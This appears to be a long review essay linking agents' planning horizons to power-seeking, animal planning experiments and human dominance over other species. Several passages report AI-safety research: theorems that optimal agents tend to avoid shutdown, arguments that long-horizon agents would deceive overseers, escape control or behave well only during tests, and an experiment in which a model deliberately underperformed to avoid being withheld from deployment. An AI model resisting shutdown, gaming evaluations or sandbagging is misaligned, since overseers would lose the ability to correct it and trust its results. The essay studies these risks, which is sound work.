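This is decent evidence that a following gap doesn't leave the weaker side helpless, though the conditions were favorable. The sender reasoned only one level deeper than the receiver, the game was repeated, and the receiver had an accurate idea of how ordinary opponents behave. Most importantly, the sender could earn nothing without the receiver's consent. Refusing wouldn't deter an opponent that could take what it wanted in one move or no longer needed the other side's cooperation. Alon and colleagues' receiver also never improves its model of the opponent. *Towards Efficient Detection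 and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) describes an algorithm that tries to do this by learning a response once it detects an unfamiliar strategy.

### What a longer horizon makes worth acquiring

A longer horizon also changes which assets an agent wants to own. An asset that costs 10 now and yields 1 on every later step is worth buying only if the agent's discount factor exceeds 10/11. An agent that instead counts all rewards equally up to a cutoff and ignores the rest must look at least 11 steps ahead to see a profit.

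The most that an agent should pay for such an asset is γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 if its discount factor is 0.5, 9 if it is 0.9, and 99 if it is 0.99. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that owns the asset will therefore sell it to one with 0.99 at any price between 9 and 99. Both fully understand the deal and are better off by their own standards, so there is no gap of either kind. But after enough such trades, the more patient agent owns all the long-lived assets. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society whose members differ in patience would end up this way, and in 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version for households that cannot borrow against future wages.

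### A theorem about options and power

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same intermediate things, such as energy, money or their own survival, because these are useful for almost any goal. In an example from Arbital, an observer who didn't know the purpose of an alien machine might still recognize that it was gathering and distributing energy efficiently. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) gave the idea a mathematical form.

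They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E averages over many possible reward functions, each of which assigns a reward to every state, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

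An agent that looks further ahead can be less likely to choose shutdown, as a small example shows. An agent stands at a junction where one door leads to permanent shutdown and the other leads to a corridor with three rooms, any of which it can settle in for good. Each place has a different reward per step, and we consider every way of assigning these rewards to the places. With a discount factor of 0, the agent compares only the rewards of shutdown and the corridor, so it chooses shutdown in half of the assignments. With a discount factor very close to 1, the corridor's reward barely affects the choice. The agent goes to the best of the four permanent places, which is shutdown in only a quarter of the assignments. With 999 rooms, shutdown would be the best in only one in a thousand.

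Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any reward function, they considered all the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states. If the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1, and could remain forever in at least one state other than shutdown, then avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least as many of these reassignments as shutting down. The main idea of the proof is to swap rewards. Whenever shutdown is best, exchanging its reward with that of another permanent state makes the other state best, so each reassignment that favors shutdown is matched by a different one that favors avoiding it.

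A second result holds for every discount factor, but it covers far fewer environments than the theorem for a discount factor of 1. It requires that the options behind one door include an exact copy of the options behind the other, and that the agent have no third way to reach either set. In the paper's main example, which resembles the junction, the original proof showed that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the reassignments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised that bound to three-quarters.

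### Does the theorem apply to trained systems?

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent fully observes. Trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but expect their main conclusions to carry over. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies. Turner and colleagues also note that the theorem counts every reassignment equally, whereas designers try to choose good reward functions. They only conjecture that optimal policies with a discount factor near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, which is the claim closest to the usual fear.

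The philosopher David Thorstad presses these points much harder in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. If its own reward function favors shutdown, it will shut down, even if most reshuffled versions favor staying on. The number that favor staying on would matter if training could easily have produced any of the reshuffled versions instead, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

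Another objection supposes that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either designers can remove the danger by adding harmless states, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as one state, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do. This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that trained agents will accept shutdown. Whether they do depends on the rewards they receive in training.

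Thorstad also separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power regardless of the consequences. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI system with several goals might hold back in the same way. As evidence that current systems understand such limits, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a search for a cancer cure, but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a long task.

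### Agents that plan for the long term

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that if developers give an advanced system the goal of maximizing its reward and keep the power to withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it gets the chance. They think other agents that plan over long periods would also have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control.

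The horizon matters here as it does for the asset that costs 10. Taking control would probably require effort and reduce the agent's reward at first, and increase it only later, so an agent that cares only about the next few steps would have little reason to do it. The argument assumes that training produces an agent that pursues reward itself, rather than one that just has habits that earned reward in the past.

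Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests would reveal the problem in a sufficiently capable agent. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an account of the article from the research center where Cohen worked, explains that developers want to know whether a system would try to escape human control, but a realistic test might give it an opportunity to do so. In a safer test, a patient agent that recognized the situation would have good reason to behave well, because passing would give it more freedom later. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

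A ban would give up a large benefit if such agents are useful because they can carry out long projects. Some AI safety researchers argue that this ability can hardly exist without goals. Any long project runs into unforeseen obstacles, and an agent that changed direction at each one would rarely finish. An agent that reliably succeeds must therefore keep returning to some target. From the outside, this looks like wanting something, whatever is going on inside the agent. The target may not be the one the developers intended. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, but people want a looser set of things, such as food, sex and admiration, and they invented contraception. If an agent has learned to overcome obstacles in general, it may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

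The argument is persuasive about persistence during a task, but less persuasive about what the agent wants afterward or how many kinds of obstacles it will try to overcome. For example, a contractor may spend two years getting a difficult bridge built and still stop work when the client cancels the contract.

An agent can also have long-range knowledge without long-range goals. Knowing that a person is saving for retirement helps predict what they will do in the next 15 minutes, so an agent that cared only about those 15 minutes would still have reason to learn how people's lives unfold over decades. Long projects may not always require long plans, either. A research system could make substantial progress by repeatedly choosing the experiment that would best distinguish between the leading theories, without planning beyond the next result. This approach would work less well for building a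 railway, because the first mile of track is useless without the rest.

A short horizon gives little protection if an agent's actions are scored on their long-term effects. Suppose an agent cares only about the score of its next action, but the score comes from a model that predicts the action's long-term results. If the model is accurate and scores gaining control as a good result, the agent will act much like a long-term planner.

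Another approach is to keep the long horizon and change the agent's preferences about shutdown. In one proposed design, the agent prefers one outcome to another only when both involve running for the same length of time. It would try to do as well as possible whether it ran for 100 steps or 1,000, but would have no preference between the two lengths. Under some further conditions, such an agent would never give anything up to make a longer run more likely, so it would not resist shutdown. It could still pursue a distant goal skillfully for as long as people let it run.

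## Experiments on how far animals plan

Animals differ widely in how far they can see and how far ahead they act, so comparing them is one way to check the formal results. In theory, better observation helps only an agent that can act on it, and planning further ahead helps only when forecasts are good enough. If this also holds for animals, planning should have evolved where they could see a long way and had a real choice about what to do next.

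### The view from the water's edge

About 385 million years ago, some fish began to evolve into land animals. The neuroscientist Malcolm MacIver, the paleontologist Lars Schmitz and colleagues argued in *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates* (2017) that eyes changed first, though most accounts concentrate on limbs and lungs. They measured the skulls and eye sockets of 59 fossil animals from before, during and after the transition. According to *Vision, Not Limbs, Led Fish Onto Land 385 Million Years Ago* (2017), from MacIver's university, Northwestern, the average socket grew from 13 to 36 millimeters over 12 million years, before these animals had limbs for walking. The eyes also moved from the sides of the head to the top, where a crocodile has them.

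Large eyes use a lot of energy and extend an animal's view only slightly under water. Quanta Magazine's *Why Did Life Move to Land?* (2017) reports MacIver's estimates that the larger eye extended the view from just over six meters to nearly seven in water, and from 200 meters to 600 in air. Larger eyes and seeing through air together made the view roughly 100 times as long. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, the animal could watch about a million times as much space. MacIver and Schmitz think these animals lay in the water with their eyes above the surface and saw millipedes, centipedes and spiders, which had been living on land for 50 million years with no vertebrates to eat them. Any animal that could briefly lurch ashore would then have had an advantage.

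The order of events is decent evidence for this. MacIver had expected the eyes to grow after the move to land, but in the fossils they grew before it. In animals that later returned to the water, the sockets shrank to 14 millimeters.

The link to planning is more speculative, because no one can tell from eye sockets how an animal made decisions. MacIver argues that a fish often sees a predator only when it is about a body length away, so the fish can do little but react, while an animal that sees danger from hundreds of meters away has time to compare several responses. Barbara Finlay, an evolutionary neuroscientist at Cornell University, told Quanta Magazine that she doubted vision alone gave rise to planning, and pointed to salmon, which rely on smell to migrate upstream.

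### A simulated chase

Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, used a simulation to find out when being able to see far makes planning worthwhile. On a grid of 15 by 15 cells, a prey animal starts in one fixed cell and tries to reach safety in another, at least 14 moves away. A predator starts in a random cell and moves, on average, one and a half times as fast as the prey. It heads for the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moves at random.

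Some of the prey plan before each move by simulating their own possible moves and the predator's replies, starting from the predator's position, or a guess at it if the predator is out of sight. This produces a branching tree of possible futures, much like the one a chess program searches. The animal stops after a set number of simulated states, from 1 to 5,000, makes a move that did well in the simulations, looks around and starts again. Even with 5,000 states, it can explore the possibilities only about six moves ahead, so no animal works out the whole route to safety.

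Other prey act by habit. They choose from a library of complete routes on which planning prey survived, favoring those that have worked best before, and follow the chosen route to the end whatever the predator does.

The researchers first put the prey in open water and let it see between one and five cells ahead. Extra planning raised the survival rate more when the prey could see further. But habit did about as well as the most thorough planning at every visual range, because nearly all the successful routes were alike. They kept to the edge of the grid, as many real animals do when frightened.

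On land, the prey could see across the whole grid except where obstacles blocked its view. The researchers generated 200 landscapes at ten levels of clutter. Planning beat habit only at the middle levels, where patches of cover alternated with open ground. There, planning prey hid behind obstacles and lured the predator out of the way before running. With very few or very many obstacles, successful routes were again much alike, and habit did about as well as planning. When the researchers limited how far planning prey could see in the patchy landscapes to five cells or fewer, it did no better than prey that had a full view and acted by habit.

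Mugan and MacIver compared the gaps between simulated obstacles with those in real habitats and concluded that planning should help most in savanna-like landscapes such as the Okavango Delta in Botswana. They expect it to help little over a bare seabed or inside a coral reef. Even in patchy landscapes, prey that followed habit in secluded cells and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas survived about as often as prey that planned before every move.

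The simulation probably overstates how much planning would help a real animal. The prey had a perfect map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. An animal with a poor model may do worse by planning further ahead, as Jiang and colleagues showed. The simulated habits were also unusually rigid. Prey acting on habit ignored the predator once it had set off, whereas a real lizard acting on habit will still swerve when a hawk changes direction. Part of the planner's advantage in patchy terrain may therefore come from checking on the predator after each move rather than from planning ahead. However, the simulation also favored habit in one way, because the prey acting on habit received its routes from the planners, while a real animal would have to risk its life to discover them.

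### Mice against a robot

MacIver's group later built a physical version of the chase, described in *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* (Lai, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024). A mouse has to cross a hexagonal arena more than two meters wide, with movable obstacles, to get water while a robot pursues it and fires puffs of air at it. When the robot was present and the arena was moderately cluttered, mice took more varied routes and paused more often. They peeked around obstacles during the pauses, and sometimes seemed to lure the robot away from where they needed to go, much as the simulated prey had done.

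Peeking takes time but provides information, and mice do it even when they are not frightened. EPFL's *Mice actively seek better views to make visual decisions* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which mice moved to get more informative views of partly hidden objects, and adjusted their movements to how much they could already see.

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) put AI agents into a simulated copy of the robot arena. Its main agent was TD-MPC2, the planner with a learned world model that *HaM-World* used for comparison. TD-MPC2 reached the goal without being caught about 80% of the time, compared with 86% for live mice, but it behaved very differently. Mice waited near the entrance, followed walls and visited 77% of the arena. The AI agent usually took a direct path, even when it could not see the predator, and visited 21%.

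The mice look much more like planners than the AI agent does, even though the agent was designed to plan. The agent's objective may explain some of the difference. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for a puff of air, so a direct run with an 80% chance of success was worth 0.6 points on average. If waiting to locate the robot raised the chance to 90%, the run would be worth 0.8 points before accounting for the delay. Waiting would then be better only if the agent discounted that value by less than a quarter. Mice may dislike the puff more than the agent did. When Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties by 200 during training, the agent explored more and kept closer to the walls, although it still didn't wait at the entrance as mice do. A further change that made it avoid uncertain actions brought its movements much closer to those of the mice. Caution can therefore come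 from a strong dislike of capture as well as from a longer planning horizon.

### Why the view was not enough

Being able to see far seems not to have been enough for planning to evolve quickly in the first land vertebrates, since amphibians, their closest living counterparts, show little sign of it. Osvath and Johansson (2024), in *A short natural history of mental time travels*, point out that amphibian brains still resemble those of lobe-finned fish in several ways. Amphibians have kept the Mauthner neurons, which trigger a fish's split-second escape, and their hippocampus, a region that supports mental maps, changed little. Their cerebellum is smaller than in lobe-finned fish. Most amphibians must also stay near water, and basking too long can fatally dehydrate them, so they have little use for planning long journeys.

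The next changes came about 60 million years later, when the ancestors of reptiles, birds and mammals evolved waterproof skin and eggs that could hatch on dry land. Lizards have a more developed hippocampus than amphibians and can learn to navigate in more ways. One lizard species returns to a place where it found food 24 hours earlier, which researchers have not yet reported in any amphibian.

Osvath and Johansson think the largest step was warm-bloodedness, which birds and mammals evolved separately. A warm-blooded animal has at least 20 times as many neurons as a cold-blooded land animal of the same size, uses about 20 times as much energy, and eats roughly ten times as much food by weight. It can also travel far at night or in cold weather. They hypothesize that the ability to simulate events evolved mainly because it helped these animals find enough food. An animal that remembers where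 food was, and how that depended on the weather or the time of day, can compare several trips before using energy on one.

In the 1930s the psychologist Edward Tolman noticed that rats often stopped at a fork in a maze and looked one way and then the other. Later recordings showed that during such pauses, cells in the hippocampus that normally fire when the rat is at particular places become active in patterns representing the routes ahead.

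The warm-bloodedness hypothesis fits these facts, but it rests on only two independent cases, birds and mammals, which also differ from reptiles in many other ways. Researchers have run few comparable tests on amphibians and reptiles, so some of the apparent contrast may reflect a lack of study. Amphibians, a more informative case, gained long-range vision without becoming notable planners, so a large improvement in observation didn't by itself lead to longer planning.

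### Storing breakfast and saving tools

Researchers test planning directly by giving an animal the chance to prepare for a future event. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues at the University of Cambridge did this with western scrub jays, birds that hide food and come back for it. For six days, each jay woke alternately in two rooms at opposite ends of its cage. One room always had breakfast and the other never did. In the evenings the birds ate powdered nuts, which they could not store. Then one evening the researchers gave them whole pine nuts and put a tray for hiding food in each room. The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, the jays got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog kibble in the other, and they tended to store in each room the food it usually lacked.

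The birds appeared to plan one night ahead. The experiment's strongest feature is that each bird had only one test evening, so it could not have learned from earlier trials that storing nuts in the room where it went hungry was useful.

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call had tested bonobos and orangutans the year before. The apes first learned to use a tool to get grapes out of a device. They then entered a room containing two tools that would work on the device and six objects that would not, with the device itself out of reach. After a few minutes a keeper ushered them out and removed everything they had left behind. An hour later they could go back in and use the device. The apes carried suitable tools out and brought them back more often than expected by chance, though some did so much more reliably than others. The best bonobo and the best orangutan also did this with an overnight delay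 of 14 hours.

In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (a coauthor of the warm-bloodedness hypothesis) reported a similar experiment with five ravens. The birds had learned to open a box by dropping a particular stone tool into a tube. They saw the box without the tool, and an hour later, at another location, chose between the tool and several useless objects. When the researchers returned the box 15 minutes after the choice, the ravens had chosen the right tool and used it in nearly 80% of trials. When the delay was 17 hours, they did so in close to 90%. They did about as well with a token they could trade for food, and they usually took the tool or the token even when offered a small immediate treat instead.

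### How long animals will wait

Experiments on waiting suggest much shorter horizons. In 2007 Alexandra Rosati and colleagues let apes choose between two pieces of food now and six pieces later, then adjusted the delay until each ape chose the two options equally often. That delay was about two minutes for chimpanzees and about 74 seconds for bonobos. In earlier tests of the same choice, marmosets waited about 14 seconds and tamarins about eight.

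If an animal values six pieces of food after *t* seconds the same as two pieces now, its discount factor per second, γ, satisfies γ*ᵗ* = 1/3. A chimpanzee's discount factor is about 0.991 per second, so food loses half its value every 78 seconds, compared with every nine seconds for a marmoset. At a bonobo's rate, food an hour away would be worth less than a trillionth of food now.

Yet bonobos also saved tools overnight. Animals probably don't discount future rewards at a constant rate, and keeping a tool takes almost no effort, so even a slight expected benefit may be enough reason to keep it. The ravens' choice is harder to explain this way because they gave up a treat to keep the tool. The waiting test may mainly measure how well an animal resists food in front of it.

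The results from people support that reading. Rosati and colleagues gave human adults and chimpanzees the same choice, with snacks as the reward and a fixed two-minute delay. The chimpanzees waited in 72% of trials and the people in only 19%, though people were more willing to wait for money. The people had plenty of other food, and a few extra snacks were probably not worth a two-minute wait to them, so the difference doesn't show that chimpanzees plan further ahead than people.

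### What past reward can explain

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf (2017) objected that the ravens might not have been thinking about the future. Before the tests, the birds had repeatedly earned food with the tool and none with the other objects. A bird that had simply come to like the tool would choose it whatever it expected to happen next.

The biologist Johan Lind (2018) turned this objection into a mathematical model. His simulated animal learns how strongly to respond to each thing it meets, and also how much each thing is worth in itself. If *w* is the learned value of an object, the animal updates it after each experience by

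w ← w + α(u + w′ − w),

where *u* is the built-in value of whatever comes next, such as food, *w′* is that thing's learned value, and α is the speed of learning. Suppose the food in the box is worth 10, a small treat is worth 2, and α is 0.1. After the animal has used the tool once, the tool is worth 1. After three uses it is worth 2.7, so the animal prefers it to the treat and appears to show self-control.

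Under this formula, the animal never predicts that the box will return. The formula also doesn't include how long the animal has to keep the tool, so the animal would choose it as readily before a 17-hour delay as before a 15-minute one. This is consistent with the ravens' results, which were at least as good with the overnight delay. Associative learning of this kind reproduced the main results in Lind's simulations of the ape and raven studies.

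This shows that the experiments did not rule out a simpler explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation is true of apes and ravens. Mulcahy and Call had run a control in which apes could earn food just by bringing back the right tool, with no device to use it on, and those apes brought it back less often. But they also had a different history of rewards, so the control doesn't fully answer Lind.

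A better test makes several tools equally rewarding and varies which one the animal will need. Markus Boeckle and colleagues (2020), including two critics of the raven research, Taylor and Suddendorf, did this with New Caledonian crows. The crows saw one of two devices, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. They picked the right tool for the device they had seen over both a tool that had worked on the other device and a less attractive piece of food. A general preference for one tool cannot explain this. The crows could still have learned which tool to pick after seeing each device, but they would at least have had to remember which device they had seen.

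Learning from the results of storing food cannot explain the scrub jays' choices, since they had no such results to learn from. They might instead simply tend to store more food wherever they have found little of it. Piero Amodio and colleagues (2021), including Nicola Clayton from the original team, designed an experiment in which planning and this tendency would lead to different patterns of storage. They tested Eurasian jays, a related species, and found neither pattern. The birds spread their food about evenly between the available places. This does not refute the scrub jay result, but that result is now a weaker basis for general claims about birds than it seemed in 2007.

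The clearest evidence that animals predict the results of their actions comes from a simpler experiment. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the rats ill after they ate the pellets somewhere else. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less from the start, even though it no longer delivered pellets and pressing had never made them ill. If pressing had been only a habit, it would have continued. Rats trained for much longer did keep pressing, so the same animal can switch from prediction to habit. But the experiment requires a rat to look only one step ahead, from the lever to the pellet, and the results of tests with longer delays have more alternative explanations.

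### An AI agent that seems to plan

Researchers know exactly how an AI agent was trained and can record everything inside its network. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used this to look for planning in an agent trained by model-free learning. The agent lives in ForageWorld, a simulated grid of 96 by 96 cells, and sees only a 9 by 11 window of it at a time. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food patches run out as the agent eats and refill slowly, so it must remember several and move between them. Each time it dies, it starts again in a world with a different layout.

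The agent is a neural network with a memory that it updates at each step. It receives a reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half, and it is not trained to predict the results of its actions. The researchers did train it on one additional task, tracking its position relative to where it started. Without that task, it performed worse in large worlds but not in small ones.

Trained agents explored each new world in loops that spread out from the starting point, much as some insects do when learning their surroundings. They then mostly traveled directly between patches they had already found. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) reports that agents tended to choose patches they had visited recently and patches where they had found more food. Agents without memory could not survive for long.

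To look for planning inside the network, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to predict the agent's later position from the 512 numbers that make up the network's memory at each moment. They used the first three-quarters of each run to fit the model and the rest to test it. The predictions were good at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which they regard as a strong sign that the agent was planning.

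This is good evidence that the network's memory contains information about where the agent will go, but the agent may not be comparing possible futures. You can predict where a bus on a fixed route will be in ten minutes from its current stop and direction, without any planning on board. An agent with regular habits would be predictable for the same reason. A stronger test would be to block the usual path, or make a favorite patch worthless, and check whether the agent changes course before it has experienced the result. A similar test worked with the rats and the sugar pellets.

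Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that behavior alone can hardly show whether an agent plans, because an agent moving toward food might be following a planned route, deciding afresh at each step or using a simple rule. They suggest that planning may be a matter of degree. The distinction matters less in a familiar kind of world, where an agent that returns to the right patch 100 steps later gets the food whether it planned the trip or not. It matters more when conditions change, because an agent that can predict the effects may adjust immediately, while one that relies on past reward has to learn again.

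### Seeing too much in other minds, or too little

The search for planning in animals resembles an earlier search for language in apes, which went badly wrong. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) retells that history as a warning to AI researchers. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". A gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000 signs, and by 1978 many researchers thought they were close to holding conversations with apes.

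The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for the same from his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every session and counted what happened. The recordings showed that trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim. In his longest utterance, of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange, with little or no grammar. He seemed to have learned that making many signs eventually brought food or tickling. After Terrace published these results, the field lost its funding.

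Summerfield and colleagues blame the flaws in research on animal language on excitement about an astonishing idea, researchers' excessive attachment to their animals and their hypothesis, reliance on anecdotes without proper controls, and the lack of a clear theory of what would count as language. They see similar weaknesses in research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In some of those studies, researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then report that it took drastic steps to do so. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

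Their advice also applies to the planning tests. If the first tool-saving experiments had used several equally rewarded tools, Lind's explanation would have been a much weaker challenge. "Water bird" might have been a new name for a swan, or one sign for the water and another for the bird, and we cannot tell which from a single observation.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and miss an ability that an animal has. Elephants had done poorly in tests that required them to reach food with a stick held in the trunk. In 2011 Preston Foerder and colleagues gave a young elephant called Kandula sticks and a large cube. He ignored the sticks, rolled the cube under some hanging fruit and stood on it. The researchers suggested that holding a stick interferes with the trunk's senses of smell and touch, which elephants use to find food.

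Standard mazes may also hide planning. Lai and colleagues measured how much the distance one can see varies from place to place. Their copies of classic laboratory mazes scored between 0 and 0.17, while the most common score in satellite images of a savanna was 0.80. Animals also learn simple mazes so quickly that they soon stop pausing at the forks. If the maze never changes, the path an animal remembers is the same as the path it intends to take, and researchers still disagree about which one hippocampal activity represents. According to Mugan and MacIver, such mazes resemble settings where habit works as well as planning, so an animal that can plan would have little reason to do so.

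An AI model may also have a reason to do badly. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then told it that developers would not deploy it if it got more than half of the answers right. It scored lower than it did without the warning, and it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. If the researchers had not also tested the model without the warning, the lower score would have looked like a lack of ability.

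## What the human advantage over other species shows

Bonobos and orangutans can save a tool overnight, but people largely decide whether these apes will have forests to live in. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell based a warning about AI on this kind of dependence. In a passage reprinted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage leading to humans, and that gorillas now have essentially no future "beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

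*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues more briefly that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they will need a way to keep power forever over systems more powerful than themselves. Power here means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

Mountain gorillas depend on people even where people help them. Martha Robbins and colleagues (2011) compared gorilla groups in the Virunga mountains of central Africa. Groups with daily guards and veterinary care grew by about 4% a year, while groups without them shrank slightly. The gorillas had no say in the decision to pay for guards and could not have understood it. They do understand some threats, since fieldworkers in Rwanda reported in 2012 that young gorillas had dismantled poachers' snares, but they have no way to affect the price of farmland.

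### Large animals and the arrival of people

Most of the world's largest land animals died out over roughly the last 50,000 years. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) count 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing at least a metric ton, of which only 11 survived. Losses were moderate in Africa and southern Asia, heavier in the Americas and almost total in Australasia, and their timing varied by region. Small animals and plants lost few species.

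Svenning and colleagues conclude that humans were the main cause of the extinctions. No other extinction in the past 66 million years fell so heavily on large animals, and this one occurred in every type of environment from the Arctic to the tropics, which a change in climate would not easily explain. Juraj Bergman and colleagues looked for traces of the same events in the genomes of living species, which carry a record of past population sizes. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023), they report that 91% of 139 large species had declined. The declines became widespread on every landmass between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of *Homo sapiens* better than the climate. Bergman is also a coauthor of the Svenning review, so these are not independent opinions, although they draw on different data.

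The evidence from North America is more contested. In *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (2021), Mathew Stewart and two colleagues found that large animal numbers there correlated with climate but not with human numbers. Critics replied that nobody can estimate populations accurately for that period, and Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) defended the result. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026) reports that researchers still debate how much climate and humans each contributed, partly because there are few direct dates for the extinctions.

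Even if Stewart and colleagues are right about the numbers, hunting could still have been the cause. A population that shrinks by 2% a year halves about every 34 years and falls to a thousandth of its original size in about 340. A small, steady number of hunters could cause this decline in a slow-breeding species without seeing much change from one year to the next.

If hunters did cause these extinctions, they probably never planned to, and they destroyed a food supply that their descendants could have used. The extinctions are therefore evidence of what better methods can do, but not of longer planning. Longer planning would not always have saved the animals, either. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that the sole owner of a whale population may earn the most by killing every whale and investing the money. This happens when the owner's discount rate is well above the rate at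 which the whales can multiply and catching the last ones is still profitable.

The human role is clearest on islands, many of which people reached long after the last ice age. Polynesians settled New Zealand in about the 13th century, and the moas, giant flightless birds, were extinct within about 200 years. Many island animals had no fear of hunters. In the Galápagos in 1835, Charles Darwin pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of a gun. William Cooper and colleagues (2014) compared 66 lizard species and found that island lizards let a person come closer before fleeing, especially on remote islands. Fleeing takes time away from feeding, so animals gain little from fear where there are few predators.

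Some animals can learn quickly if they survive their first encounters with a predator. Joel Berger and colleagues (2001) played recorded wolf howls to moose in the Yellowstone region, where wolves had recently returned after decades. Mothers that had lost calves to wolves became much more alert to the howls within a single generation. Moa had less chance to learn, because they bred slowly and often died in their first encounter with a hunter.

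### Killing rates and body weight

Modern hunting and fishing are easier to measure. *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015) draws on 2,125 estimates of the share of an adult prey population that a predator kills each year. The median rate for humans was up to 14 times that for other predators. The 14-fold figure is for marine fish, according to Raincoast Conservation Foundation's *The human super predator revealed* (2015). On land, people killed large carnivores at nine times the rate of other predators, but killed herbivores such as deer at about the same rate.

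The figure for fish is partly misleading because it compares humans with other predators one species at a time, and most species that eat a given fish eat very little of it, as the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn explains in Sustainable Fisheries UW's *The unique ecology of human predators*. In one case from the survey, 15 species feed on the round sardinella. Their median predation rate is 1% a year, but the top three rates are 71%, 44% and 40%. Across 223 fish stocks, Hilborn found that fishing removed only about half as many adults as natural causes (mostly predation). Taking one species at a time does make sense for comparing humans with other agents, but the best comparison is with each fish's leading predator rather than the median one.

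Humans stand out more clearly in how many species they use. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, found that people kill or capture about 15,000 of some 47,000 vertebrate species. Over the same territory, people use five to 300 times as many species as each of 19 other predators. They eat only about 55% of the species they use. The rest become pets, medicines, trophies, clothing or serve other purposes, so people find resources in animals that other predators have no use for.

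Humans' effect on other mammals shows in those mammals' total weight. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million metric tons in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals together. Wild mammals now weigh less than half that, while humans and domesticated mammals weigh about 1,100 million tons. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts wild mammals' share of the total at 5%. Researchers have population counts for only about 6% of wild land mammal species, but the share would stay well below 10% under other assumptions.

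Taking food and land from other animals explains only a small part of this growth. About 100,000 years ago, all land mammals weighed about 120 million tons. If people and livestock had only replaced those animals ton for ton, they would weigh about a ninth of what they do now. The rest of the growth depends on resources that no other animal could use, such as fossil fuels, synthetic fertilizer and high-yield crops.

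### Evolutionary traps

An animal can also come to harm by doing what worked for its ancestors. Mayflies find water by the polarized light it reflects and lay their eggs there. Dry asphalt reflects light in a similar way, sometimes more strongly than a pond does, so mayflies also lay eggs on roads, where the eggs die. In 2002 the biologists Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman described such cases as evolutionary traps. The environment has changed faster than the animals could adapt, so a cue that used to guide them well now leads them to a bad choice.

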